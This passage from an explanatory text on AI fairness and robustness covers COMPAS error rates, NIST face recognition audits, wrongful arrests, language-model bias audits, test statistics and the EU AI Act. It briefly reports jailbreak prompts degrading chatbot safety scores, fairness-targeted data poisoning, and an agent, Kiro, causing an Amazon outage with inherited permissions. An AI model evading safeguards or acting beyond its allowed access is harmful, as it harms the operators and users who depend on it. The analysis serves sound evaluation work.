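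ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and matched their names and birth dates with court records. To compare errors, they used 7,214 defendants whom they could follow for two years. They counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets. Their counts give these rates:

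| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among those rated higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

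ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

Northpointe, the developer, replied that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races. The last row of the table broadly supports this. ProPublica accepted that about 60% of the higher-risk labels were right for each group, but objected that the mistakes still fell mainly on Black defendants. Three other researchers, Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel, reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the justice research institute where Bechtel worked.

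Northpointe also argued that the two groups had very similar ROC curves, which ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* disputes. An ROC curve shows the share of reoffenders a score correctly flags and the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags at every possible cut-off. Similar curves mean that the score ranks people about equally well within each group, but a single cut-off for everybody can still fall at a different point on each curve. In Broward County, the higher-risk label applied to 72% of Black reoffenders and 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 52% and 23% for white defendants.

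Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's data also had a flaw. The reporters had applied the two-year limit correctly to people who didn't reoffend but not to those who did, so they kept too many reoffenders. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45% and makes the PPVs in the table too high. It has little effect on the false positive rates, which concern only people with no new arrest, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

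The score had a clearer bias against women. Among defendants rated high risk, 61% of the men reoffended within two years but only 48% of the women, so the same label overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County wasn't using it.

### Why both sides could be right

Simple arithmetic connects the two sides' measures. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, and let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. In a group of N people, the number of correct flags is

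TP = N × p × TPR

If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, divides these false flags by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend. N cancels out, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Two groups with the same PPV and TPR but different base rates must therefore have different false positive rates, unless the score makes no false flags or catches nobody. Suppose the PPV and TPR are both 0.6 and each group has 1,000 people:

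| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| False flags | 200 | 120 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

People who are flagged are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. This can happen even if Northpointe's formula doesn't include race.

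A developer could equalise the false positive rates by using a stricter cut-off for the first group, but a flag would then mean something different for each group, and two people with the same score might be treated differently. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related, more general result in 2016: a risk score can't meet both kinds of requirement at once unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

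Better predictions reduce the conflict. If PPV and TPR were both 0.9 in the example, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4%. COMPAS was much less accurate. Given two defendants, one of whom reoffended sooner, it ranked them correctly 64% of the time by ProPublica's estimate and 68% by Northpointe's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The arithmetic doesn't settle which measure a court should use. A judge deciding how to interpret a label has reason to care about predictive value. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about the false positive rate, because that mistake may mean weeks in jail. For decisions about detention, ProPublica's measure seems more important, but a racial gap in it isn't enough to show that the score is unfair, since part of the gap follows from the base rates.

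The base rates are doubtful because they count arrests, not crimes. ProPublica quotes an earlier study of another risk score, which suggested that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. If the police were more likely to arrest Black defendants for the same conduct, some of the flags counted as correct reflected differences in policing rather than in conduct. ProPublica's criticism and Northpointe's defence depend equally on these arrest records.

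### Facial recognition, from early audits to current tests

The true answer is much easier to establish in face recognition, where a test needs only pairs of photographs and a record of whether each pair shows the same person.

In the audit that made the subject famous, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018 tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These programs weren't designed to identify anyone, and NIST complains that press coverage still confuses such "analysis" with recognition.

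NIST published a large audit of face recognition software in December 2019. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from government databases, as Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* reported. Most of the algorithms performed differently across groups, according to the press release reproduced in Price (2019), *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*. ITIF, a technology think tank, drew the opposite lesson in *The Critics Were Wrong*, stressing that some of the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives and that most algorithms missed fewer Black men than white men. Both accounts were accurate, but they described different algorithms and different errors, so a police force needs the results for the particular algorithm it buys.

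The current results still vary widely. NIST's 2025 document gives false match rates for one algorithm, meaning how often it declares that photographs of two different people show the same person. The comparisons used good portraits of people of the same sex, age group and country of birth:

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Men born in Poland, aged 20 to 35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Women born in Kenya, aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 |
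| Women born in Nigeria, over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

The last rate is more than 200 times the first. Country of birth alone makes a large difference. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the scientist who presents NIST's tests, includes a chart for the same algorithm in which false matches were about 15 times as common among men aged 20 to 35 born in Ghana as among those born in Poland.

NIST attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of poor lighting on dark skin and a camera not adjusted for a very tall person. False matches vary between groups even with excellent photographs, partly because some groups are scarce in the training data. Better cameras would therefore reduce missed matches but do little about the differences in false matches, which are the larger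 problem in NIST's tests.

Small rates become important when software searches a database, because every stored photograph is another chance of a false match. NIST illustrates this with an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, the expected numbers of false matches per search are

Women: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2

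Men: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008

In 1,000 searches for women who aren't in the database, about 200 would return another person, compared with about eight in 1,000 for men, even though the database holds four times as many men.

NIST also ran real searches in a database of border photographs. One algorithm returned false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which explains a small part of the gap. Another algorithm's false match rate for other groups was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women, so large differences aren't inevitable. NIST says that some developers have reduced such differences since 2019.

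Who suffers from a false match depends on how the system is used. At a pharmacy that checks customers' identities, a false match may help a fraudster. At a stadium that scans the crowd for banned people, almost nobody is on the list, so nearly everyone falsely matched will be an innocent spectator.

### How a false match becomes an arrest

Hoffmann counted at least eleven wrongful arrests in the AIID. In the best known, Detroit police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop. Software compared a still from the security video with a database and suggested an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. The police put that photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had watched the video but hadn't witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams, and officers arrested him outside his home in January 2020.

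The police treated the line-up as a second piece of evidence, but it added very little to the first. The software had searched for someone who looked like the man in the video, so a person comparing the photographs with the same video was likely to choose the software's match too.

Investigators often run face searches without a similarity threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent, and Grother describes the algorithm's false alarm rate as 100%. Avoiding a misidentification then depends on the person who reviews the list.

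Grother's talk cites a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues, who gave people lists of candidates from passport software. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better.

Ordinary police work could have prevented many of the arrests. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 US police departments had arrested people after software picked them out, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In the wrongful arrests it examined, officers had skipped steps such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos. Nijeer Parks, arrested by New Jersey police in 2019, said he had been about 30 miles away at the time of the crime.

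So bad procedure turned false matches into arrests, but biased software could still determine who was at risk from it. An algorithm that confuses Black faces more often will show a careless detective more convincing lookalikes.

### Swapping names in front of a language model

Auditors of language models can change a person's group and keep everything else the same, which ProPublica couldn't do. They typically change the name on a CV and ask the model to score it again.

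In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

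David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose the better candidate from pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases. They also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so the order of the CVs affected the choice more than the candidates' sex did. An audit that always listed the men first could have reported a bias against women.

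Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions to avoid discrimination worked in simple tests, but that differences of up to 12% in interview rates appeared when they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be highly selective. The differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the reverse of An and colleagues' result for Black men. An earlier study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found a strong preference for white and male names, but it tested models that sort CVs differently, by measuring how similar two texts are.

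In a 2024 experiment with real mortgage data, Donald Bowen and colleagues found that Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for language models to approve them at the same rate. Telling the models to use no bias removed the approval gap on average, but Karvonen and Marks's results are a reason to test such an instruction in the actual product before relying on it.

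The largest of these audits, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Mahmud Omar and colleagues, 2025), gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the medical details justified. Some differences may be defensible, since a doctor might reasonably plan differently for a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover, but it is hard to think of a medical reason for giving richer patients more scans.

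The direction of bias in the hiring audits depends on the model, the prompt and the task. The audits therefore don't show that language models consistently favour white men or any other group, and an employer can't rely on an audit of somebody else's system. Developers have also replaced most of the models in these studies.

Name-swapping also misses some bias, because it detects a model's reaction to the name but not to the rest of the CV. A model could treat Emily and Greg identically and still mark down every career break, which would affect more women than men. These audits also can't calculate false positive rates or predictive values, because there is no correct answer for each CV to compare with the model's output.

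### What one case can show

ProPublica's original article opened with the cases of two people. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had taken a child's bicycle, received a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery who had stolen tools from a shop, received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another crime.

The two cases show that COMPAS could be badly wrong, but they don't show that race was the reason. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, after controlling for race, previous crimes and later reoffending. Borden's age could therefore explain much of the difference between the two scores. The evidence of a racial pattern came from the thousands of other defendants.

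The same analysis found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after similar adjustments. It can't establish the cause of this difference, because COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers that the analysis didn't include, and its formula is secret.

A single wrongful arrest is ambiguous in the same way. In NIST's calculation, the number of false matches depends on who the police search for, who is in the database and how often the software confuses people. If a force searches mostly for Black suspects in a database of mostly Black people, most of its wrongful arrests will be of Black people even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone. The harm would still be unequal, but a better algorithm wouldn't remove the disparity. The record of one arrest seldom has enough detail to separate these causes.

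A single case can prove more if it can be rerun with only the group changed. For example, the sentence-rating program in AVID rated a neutral phrase differently depending on the country named. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, two runs that differ only in the group and give different outputs prove that the group affected the result. Language models often vary from one run to the next, so testing them this way requires repeated runs. Showing whether the effect consistently favours one group also requires many different inputs.

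How many cases an audit needs depends on the size of the gap. By the usual statistical standard, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, an audit that compares separate people needs roughly these numbers:

| Rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 45% and 23%, as in COMPAS's false positives | 70 |
| 50% and 47% | 4,300 |
| 50% and 49% | 39,000 |

Matched pairs can reduce the number of decisions needed to detect bias, but a gap of one to three percentage points, like the one An and colleagues estimated for hiring, is still far too small for an employer to notice in a few dozen decisions. The people must also be comparable. Thousands of loan refusals are weak evidence of bias if the auditor doesn't know the applicants' incomes and debts.

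It is also a mistake to treat an audit as a count of victims. Hoffmann writes that COMPAS likely contributed to "thousands of unjust decisions" in two years, because ProPublica's analysis covered more than 18,000 people. But ProPublica calculated its error rates from 7,214 defendants, of whom 805 were Black people with a higher-risk label and no new arrest. ProPublica's tables don't show what the judges decided in those cases, or what they would have decided without the score.

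This makes the AIID's rule on statistical disparities awkward. Under it, a wrongful arrest is an incident even if nobody can tell whether bias played a part, while an audit that establishes bias across thousands of people may be only an issue. The AIID does have a record for COMPAS, which includes articles on both sides of the dispute, among them ACSH's *ProPublica Is Wrong In Charging Racial Bias In An Algorithm* (2018). Counting that record as a case of bias means taking a side in the dispute.

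## How does a failure pattern become a requirement?

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit gives a police force good reason to want better face search software, but a supplier can't test a product against "no more cases like that one". Somebody has to turn the case into a claim that a test could prove false. That takes five steps:

1. Name the property that failed.
2. Choose a measure of it.
3. Set a threshold that the system must meet.
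4. Specify the conditions of the test.
5. Assign someone to monitor the system in use.

### From a wrongful arrest to a specification

Suppose a police force wants to buy software that searches a gallery of one million photographs.

The Williams case may have been a failure of robustness, fairness or both. The search used a still from a security video, so poor image quality may have contributed, which would be a robustness problem. Williams is Black, and if the algorithm confused Black faces more often than others, there was also a fairness problem. The police force can write a requirement without knowing which it was, because either problem would produce a false match. It can name false matches as the failure and ask for separate results for poor images and for each demographic group.

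A supplier might offer a false match rate of one in 100,000 per comparison, which sounds excellent. But each search compares one face with the whole gallery, so the expected number of false matches is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

A more useful measure is the share of searches that return at least one wrong person when the right person isn't in the gallery. For a false match rate f and a gallery of N photographs, that share is roughly

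1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

| False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches per search | Searches with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

If the force will accept a false match in one search out of 100, it needs a false match rate of one in 100 million, a thousand times better than the supplier's offer. The supplier can get closer to that by raising the similarity score required for a match, but the software will then miss more culprits who are in the gallery. The force therefore also needs a limit on missed matches, because otherwise a program that never reported anyone would meet the requirement.

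The figure of one in 100 can't be calculated. If the force runs 5,000 searches a year for people who aren't in the gallery, that rate would produce 50 false leads. Whether 50 is tolerable depends on whether detectives treat a match as a tip or as grounds for an arrest. The figure also rules out searches without a similarity threshold, because they always return somebody.

The test conditions should resemble the work. The force will search with stills from shop cameras, so results from passport portraits say little about how well the software will do. The force also needs results by group, because NIST's published rates for one algorithm differed more than 200-fold. Suppose the software achieves one in 100 million for most people but is 200 times worse for a group that supplies 100,000 of the photographs. A search for an absent member of that group would return, from that group alone,

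100,000 × 200/100,000,000 = 0.2

false matches. About 18% of those searches would produce a wrong person, although the average over everybody might still look acceptable.

Monitoring matters because conditions will change. If the gallery grows to five million photographs, false matches become five times as common even with the same software. The supplier may update the model, or shops may install different cameras. Somebody at the force therefore needs access to the search logs and investigation results, and the authority to suspend the system.

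### What a passed test proves

Suppose a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A system with a higher failure rate than 3/n would get through the test less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say that the test bounds the failure rate at 3/n with 95% confidence. A clean run of 300 trials supports a claim of less than 1%, and a claim of less than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

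A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. A developer who sees one mistake in 30,000 trials can therefore no longer claim a rate below one in 10,000. Making that claim would take about 47,000 trials in total, with no further mistakes.

Good systems can fail the test too. The police force could check its limit of one false match per 100 searches by running 300 searches and rejecting the software after any false match. But software with a true rate of one in 200, half the allowed rate, would pass only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows a few false matches would be fairer to the supplier and no less strict.

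The trials also have to be independent, which is often the hardest condition to meet. A car camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, probably on one road and in one kind of weather. In face recognition, about 24,500 photographs make 300 million pairs, which would be enough to establish a false match rate below one in 100 million if the pairs were independent. But each photograph appears in more than 24,000 of those pairs, so a few unusual faces can affect many results, and the real uncertainty is larger than the 3/n rule gives.

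### Attackers and new conditions

The bound assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive. Attackers choose their inputs, so the bound doesn't apply to attacks.

A random test can be badly misleading, as in the simple stop-sign model from the discussion of attacks. A tester could add faint random grain to the picture 30,000 times, see no failures, and correctly conclude that such grain causes fewer than one failure in 10,000 trials. An attacker who chose the direction of each change would still make the model fail on that picture every time.

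Language models show a similar gap between normal use and attack. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, reports results from AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether chatbots help with dangerous or illegal requests. Most models scored "good" or "very good" in normal use. When testers added prompts designed to get round the safeguards, nearly every model's score dropped, some by a full grade or more.

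A requirement about attacks therefore needs a different form, one that states what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and how much effort the test allows. A buyer might require that three specialists with full access to the model fail to break it in two weeks. Passing that test would show that an attack takes a lot of effort, but it wouldn't show that attacks are rare. A mathematical proof of the kind Wing wanted would cover every change of a given type, including the ones no tester thought of, but an attacker could still use another type.

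Distribution shift is easier to handle if the tester knows what will change. The pedestrian detector's test images were 95% daytime. Suppose an improved version gets all of 30,000 images with the same mix right. Only 1,500 of them show night-time scenes, so the upper bound on its failure rate at night is 3/1,500, or one in 500. For vans that do half their driving at night, the test can't rule out an overall failure rate of about one in 1,000, ten times the rate the developer would advertise. If the test images included no snow, the test gives no bound for snow.

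### How the properties entered official texts

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements. One was "technical robustness and safety", which included resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy and reliability. Another was "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The guidelines had no legal force, but they became the conceptual basis of the EU's AI Act.

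*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) shows that the meaning of "robustness" narrowed as the EU developed the Act. A 2020 Commission white paper discussed resistance to attack under robustness and accuracy. The first draft of the Act, in 2021, moved it to "cybersecurity", and the final Act keeps that division, with accidental disturbances under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity.

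The AI Act's distinction between robustness and cybersecurity is roughly the one between noise and attack, and it makes sense because the two need different tests. But machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, so an engineer may look for the rule on adversarial examples in the wrong paragraph. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers accidents as well as attacks. A certificate under that law can count as evidence of cybersecurity under the AI Act, so Nolte and colleagues expect confusion about what "cybersecurity" includes.

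In January 2023, the US agency NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their risks. It lists "valid and reliable", "secure and resilient" and "fair, with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In a 2025 survey of business leaders by McKinsey and the AI Index, 33% said the framework had influenced their responsible-AI practices.

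| Property | EU guidelines (2019) | NIST framework (2023) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Article 15, as cybersecurity |
| Coping with noise and faults | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Article 15, as robustness |
| Generalisation | Technical robustness and safety, through accuracy and reliability | Valid and reliable | Article 15, through accuracy and robustness, and Article 10, through the choice of data |
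| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Article 10, as the examination and reduction of bias |

None of these texts has a separate heading for generalisation. NIST comes closest, but it treats "robustness or generalizability" as a single idea. The omission matters in practice because a hospital software company could meet a requirement that covers only accuracy by using test data from the hospitals that supplied its training data. Epic's sepsis model did well by the company's own figures but much worse in Michigan.

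### What Articles 10 and 15 demand

Articles 10 and 15 apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and systems built into products such as medical devices. The central rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

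The article names the property and some of the threats but leaves the measure, the threshold for "appropriate" and the test conditions to others. To be robust, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. Developers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The cybersecurity rules name data poisoning and adversarial examples, among other attacks. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions.

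Developers have to state their systems' accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, they must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels, such as poor lighting for a face search.

Compliance with some of the wording will be hard to test. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, or explain what role accuracy should play in measuring robustness. They also ask why a law should require products to work at all, since companies already have a commercial reason to make sure they do. The Commission answered in its impact assessment that the rules would force "substandard operators" to improve.

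Article 10 concerns the data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Three of its demands match failures described earlier:

- Developers must set out their assumptions about what the data measure. Doing so might have exposed the use of cost as a stand-in for medical need.
- The data must suit the place and setting where people will use the system. That addresses the sepsis alarm at a new hospital.
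- Developers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or rights, and take steps to reduce them.

Article 10 would require the developer of a score like COMPAS to look for bias, but it doesn't specify a measure of fairness, such as equal false positive rates or equal predictive values.

A company can't compare error rates between ethnic groups unless it knows who belongs to which group, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed the data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment of July 2026, extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The exception applies only when strictly necessary and comes with safeguards.

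### Later dates and missing standards

Neither article applies yet. The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and policing, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Standards are supposed to provide the measures and test methods that the articles lack. A standard becomes "harmonised" once the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the matching part of the law. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines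 in April and August 2025.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work. It does not specify how many false matches a company's face search may produce.

The standards most relevant to robustness and fairness are unfinished. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed those on bias, datasets and cybersecurity as drafts in July. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft on accuracy and robustness for January 2027, although the page's summary describes a standard on transparency. Developers can already use international standards on the robustness of neural networks and on unwanted bias, but only a harmonised standard brings the legal presumption of conformity.

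The draft standard on bias shows why it is difficult to turn a failure pattern into a requirement. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a June 2025 presentation by Davenport, the head of one of the working groups, outlines the draft and includes the note "help welcomed" next to the part on measures of bias. Choosing that measure is partly a political decision, because it determines which group bears more of the mistakes. So it matters who sits on the committees and what they consider. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the matter on 27 November 2026.

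Until the standards arrive, companies can use checklists. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. The checklist is a useful start, but a company could answer yes to that question even if its system failed the tests.

### Where requirements conflict

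A system that meets one requirement may do worse on another. In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial problem to prove that robustness and accuracy can conflict in principle. The problem can be restated fairly well in terms of road signs.

Suppose a program must tell stop signs from other signs. If it relies on shape alone, it is right in 90% of pictures, even under attack, because tiny changes to a picture can't disguise the shape. If it instead combines thousands of faint details in the texture, it is right in more than 99% of pictures until an attacker reverses all those details with tiny changes, and then it is almost never right.

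No cleverer program can combine the advantages. After an attack, a stop sign has the right shape and the wrong texture, so it looks exactly like a genuine picture of another sign with a misleading shape. A program that is 99% accurate on genuine pictures must have learned to trust the texture in at least nine out of ten such cases. For attacked pictures, the best it can achieve is

0.9 × 0.01/0.1 = 9%

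where 0.9 is the share of pictures with a helpful shape, 0.1 the share with a misleading one and 0.01 the error rate on genuine pictures.

The proof assumes that the reliable clue is weak and the fragile clues are strong. People recognise stop signs accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes, so clues that are both strong and reliable evidently exist for road signs. Training a network to resist attacks can also improve its accuracy. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-reading network on adversarial examples, its error rate on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

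Fairness can conflict with resistance to poisoning, as Hongyan Chang and colleagues showed in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020). Some developers make training satisfy a fairness constraint, such as equal error rates for two groups. Imagine training data with 9,500 people from a majority and 500 from a minority, and a model that gets 5% of each group wrong. An attacker adds 100 minority records with false labels, about 1% of the data. If the model contradicts all of these labels, as it should, its measured error rate for the minority becomes

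(25 + 100)/600 = 21%

So few records might have little effect on ordinary training. Under the constraint, however, the training program has to close an apparent gap between 21% and 5%, and one way to do that is to make more mistakes on the majority. The attacker gains influence because the constraint gives a small group as much weight as a large one. Such a constraint can still be justified, since many biased models result from ignoring small groups, but a developer who uses one should check the origin of the minority's data with particular care.

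The AI Index chapter reviews newer experiments. In 2024 Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on four collections of faces and tried to improve one property at a time:

| What they tried to improve | What else got better | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, by adding noise during training | Nothing reported | Explainability, fairness and accuracy, which fell by up to 33 percentage points |
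| Fairness, by adapting the training (it worked on only one of the four collections) | Nothing reported | Explainability and robustness |
| Robustness, by training on more varied images | Explainability and accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

Stanford HAI summarises the research as showing that methods for improving one property "consistently degraded others". The table supports this only in a weak sense, because the last row shows two clear gains and two small losses. The fairness method worked only on the collection with the most unequal numbers of people from different groups, so on the other collections it made other properties worse without improving fairness.

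Another experiment suggests that using more computing power can ease some conflicts between requirements. Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their patients' scans. Adding noise to protect privacy reduced the model's accuracy at recognising Alzheimer's disease by 14.8 percentage points, and hospitals with little data were affected most. Protecting the data with encryption instead kept the results fairer, but it needed two to three times as much computing power.

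The chapter also cites a comparison of 11 language models as evidence of trade-offs, but this evidence is less convincing. GPT-4 came first for both robustness and accuracy, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output. Those models differ in size, data and training, so their rankings don't show that improving one property harmed another. If anything, GPT-4's results suggest that robustness and accuracy can improve together.

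Some remedies serve several requirements. Collecting more data from a neglected group can make a model fairer and help it generalise to places where that group is larger. Better lighting and camera settings reduce missed matches for people with dark skin, which helps with both noise and bias. Developers should therefore test each system to see whether improving one property worsens another. If they report only the property that improved, the buyer cannot tell whether others got worse.

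### How often developers publish results

The AI Index looked for test results that developers had published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It covered nine tests of capabilities such as mathematics and programming, and nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour. It found 36 of the 63 possible results for capability and five of the 63 for safety and responsible behaviour.

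Three of the five belong to Claude Opus 4.5, the only model with results on more than two of the safety and responsibility tests. Only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaking. Even a full chart would have left much unmeasured, because the list has one test of fairness, BBQ, and several related to security, but none that checks whether a model copes with typing errors, poor images or other noise.

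The companies may have done the work despite these gaps. Stanford HAI notes that they run internal tests and hire people to attack their models, but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. Independent testers provide some comparable results. HELM Safety, which includes BBQ, gave most models released in 2024 and 2025 an average of 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1, so it no longer separates the leading models very well.

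Developers also have a decent excuse for not publishing fairness results. A measure that suits a hiring tool may be meaningless for a diagnostic one, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which its customers will build. Resistance to jailbreaking varies less from one use to another, so the lack of published results on it is harder to excuse. The figures describe models from 2025, and developers may have published more about later ones.

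### Failures outside the model

Critics of testing can point out that many recorded harms came from how people used a system. Police took Robert Williams into custody because they relied on a flawed line-up as well as a false match. Kiro caused an outage at Amazon because it had inherited an engineer's permissions. The Starbucks software might have met any accuracy requirement and still made workers' hours unpredictable. A company whose model passes every test could even become less careful about how the model is used.

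A better model leaves people with fewer mistakes to catch. Suppose detectives pursue one in every 50 false matches. If their software returns ten false matches per search, they would pursue 200 innocent people over 1,000 searches. If better software returns one false match per 100 searches, they would pursue one innocent person in every 5,000 searches. Detectives might trust the better software too much, but even if they pursued every false match, they would pursue only ten innocent people over 1,000 searches.

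Nolte and colleagues observe that the AI Act regulates whole systems, with an exception for general-purpose models, whereas most robustness research tests models alone. Article 15 requires "technical and organisational measures", and Article 14 requires human oversight. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt the police from that rule, which weakens it where a mistake can lead to an arrest.

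A second reviewer isn't enough. In the British visa scandal, pairs of reviewers confirmed thousands of doubtful results. The five steps can also apply to reviewers. A police force could mix lists that contain only innocent lookalikes into its staff's ordinary work and count how often they pick someone. David White ran this kind of test on passport officers and found an error rate that no buyer would accept from software.

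Requirements about permissions can be easier to check than requirements about models. If Amazon wants to make sure an agent can't delete a live service without a second person's approval, its engineers can put the rule in ordinary software and inspect it. They don't need 30,000 trials, because the block doesn't depend on the model's output. For the shift workers, the useful requirement would apply to the employer, such as giving at least two weeks' notice before any change.

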